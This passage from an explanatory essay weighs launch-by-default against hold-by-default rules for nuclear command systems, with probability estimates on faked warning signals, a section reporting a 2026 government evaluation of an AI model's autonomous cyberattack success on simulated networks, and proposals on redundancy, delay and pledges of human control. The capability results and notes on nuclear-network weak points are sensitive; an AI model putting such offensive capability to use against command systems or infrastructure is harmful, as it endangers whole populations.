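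In its 2018 nuclear review, the American government tried a threat instead, saying it would consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. This resembles North Korea's clause, except that a living president would decide. Acton thought the threat disproportionate, since a strike on a satellite would probably kill nobody. An enemy might therefore disbelieve it and attack anyway, and the president would then have to either back down or start a nuclear war.

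### AI cyberattacks in 2026

Most of the risk in the calculation came from the chance that an adversary can fake two signals at once, and better hacking tools could raise that chance. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises in breaking into a test system. About a year earlier, no model had completed any of these exercises. Mythos Preview also took over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts, an attack of 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

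At first, the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version solved it too in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

These are large and fast gains, but the simulated networks were easier to attack than a real military network. They had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it access at the start. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A nuclear network is hard to attack in large part because it is hard to get into, since its operators try to keep it physically separate from other networks. So the results do not show that an AI system could cut off communication with a country's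 nuclear forces or launch its weapons.

They do imply that skilled labour is becoming a smaller obstacle. A group that could never have hired a team of experts may be able to use software instead, which matters most for third parties with a motive to cause a false trigger. The easier targets would be contractors, suppliers and the ordinary networks that carry news and official statements in a crisis. Modernising nuclear systems may expose them further, as *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* also argues.

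In the earlier calculation, a tenfold rise in the chance of faking both signals, from 0.001 to 0.01, would cut the commander's estimate from 46 percent to about 8. That is where silence alone had left him, so the sensor would not have helped. Nobody knows the real chance of faking both signals or how much AI has changed it. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, and a sensor that responds to a physical flash is harder to fool than a database.

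### The best case for each rule

The case for default-to-launch is strongest for a country with few weapons, one leader and no submarines that can hide for months. An enemy might believe it could kill the leader, destroy most of the missiles and escape retaliation. A backup that works without the leader makes such an attack much riskier, so it could deter the enemy without ever being used. It can also make the leader less hasty, as Yarynich argued about Perimeter. Gates and a final human decision reduce the risk of a mistaken launch.

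A country in this position would rely on the gates, but it often has the fewest sensors and the poorest links, so it would be least able to build good ones. North Korea's published clause has almost no gates.

The case for default-to-hold is strongest for a country whose weapons can survive an attack. Its submarines can carry out an order that arrives a week late, so an attacker has to keep every channel cut for as long as they stay at sea. The attacker also has to be nearly certain of success, since a one-in-three chance of being destroyed should deter almost anyone. Paralysis, unlike a missile launch, can also be reversed if engineers repair a link, a successor takes office or an aircraft gets through.

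This case fails if an attack kills every person entitled to give the order, or leaves the survivors without the codes.

For a country that would still have weapons after a first strike, a rule to hold seems to give an attacker less. Only an enemy already willing to start a nuclear war could benefit from it, and that enemy could not count on preventing retaliation. Under a rule to launch, people with no hope of winning such a war could also set off a launch, as could faulty wiring. For a country that could lose all its weapons in one strike, the difference between the rules is smaller and depends on how much its enemies believe the backup would work.

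### Delay, evidence, substitutes and pledges

Waiting is the simplest way to tell jamming from destruction. If only one in a hundred harmless silences lasted a full day, while a real attack still produced one that long with probability 0.8, a day's wait would raise the commander's estimate of the probability of an attack from 8 percent to about 89 percent without any sensors. An adversary who could keep jamming all day would defeat this test, but the victim would have a day to find him. Waiting also requires a force that can survive the delay, as submarines can.

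Independent evidence helps only to the extent that its sources are independent. Lindsay recommends different kinds of equipment as well as more of it, because identical systems share the same weaknesses. Mixed equipment is harder to integrate, however, and gives people more to watch. Acton proposed replacing a few elaborate warning satellites with 20 or 30 small sensors carried on other satellites. Each would be less capable, but an enemy would have to destroy many more of them. Using AI to judge the evidence would add another weakness. AI Frontiers notes that it has proved very hard to build AI systems that an opponent cannot mislead by manipulating their inputs.

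Extra channels are not always the best use of money. Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that the United States should assume intruders will get into its nuclear command system and, if it cannot protect everything, defend a "thin line" of the most vital parts. A few well-protected channels can be safer than many weak ones. An attacker with an even chance of cutting each of three well-protected channels will cut all three only 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ten weaker ones. Matteucci also wants planners to prepare for crises in which the attacker is unknown. That would help against a third party, because a government that expects not to know who attacked has less reason to blame the obvious enemy.

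Substitute commanders protect against an attack that kills the leadership but not against one that cuts the command links, and each substitute could misuse the authority. If seven commanders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a wrongful order during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.7 percent. Requiring two of them to agree would lower this chance, but an attacker could then prevent any order by cutting them off from each other.

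Governments could also promise not to interfere with one another's command systems. Futter proposes a moratorium on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons and their command systems. Acton suggests a norm against any cyber interference with command systems and an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. Both admit that such limits would be hard to define and check. An intruder reading messages looks much like one preparing to block them. Lindsay argues more bluntly that cyber operations depend on deception, so a government willing to conduct them would also be willing to promise falsely that it won't.

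His objection is strong in the case of a state planning a first strike, which would break the pledge anyway. It is weaker for incidental attacks, where neither side wants a nuclear war and each would gain if the other's nuclear links kept working. The pledge would not bind terrorists or hackers, as the Modern War Institute article points out. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) examines the same problem with American and Chinese expertise. Acton thinks steps a country can take alone are the most promising while relations are bad.

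Another kind of pledge limits a country's own default. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states still have no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". Without one, an officer in Perimeter's reserve post could count as a human in the loop even if, as Podvig suggests, his turning the key differed little from an automatic launch.
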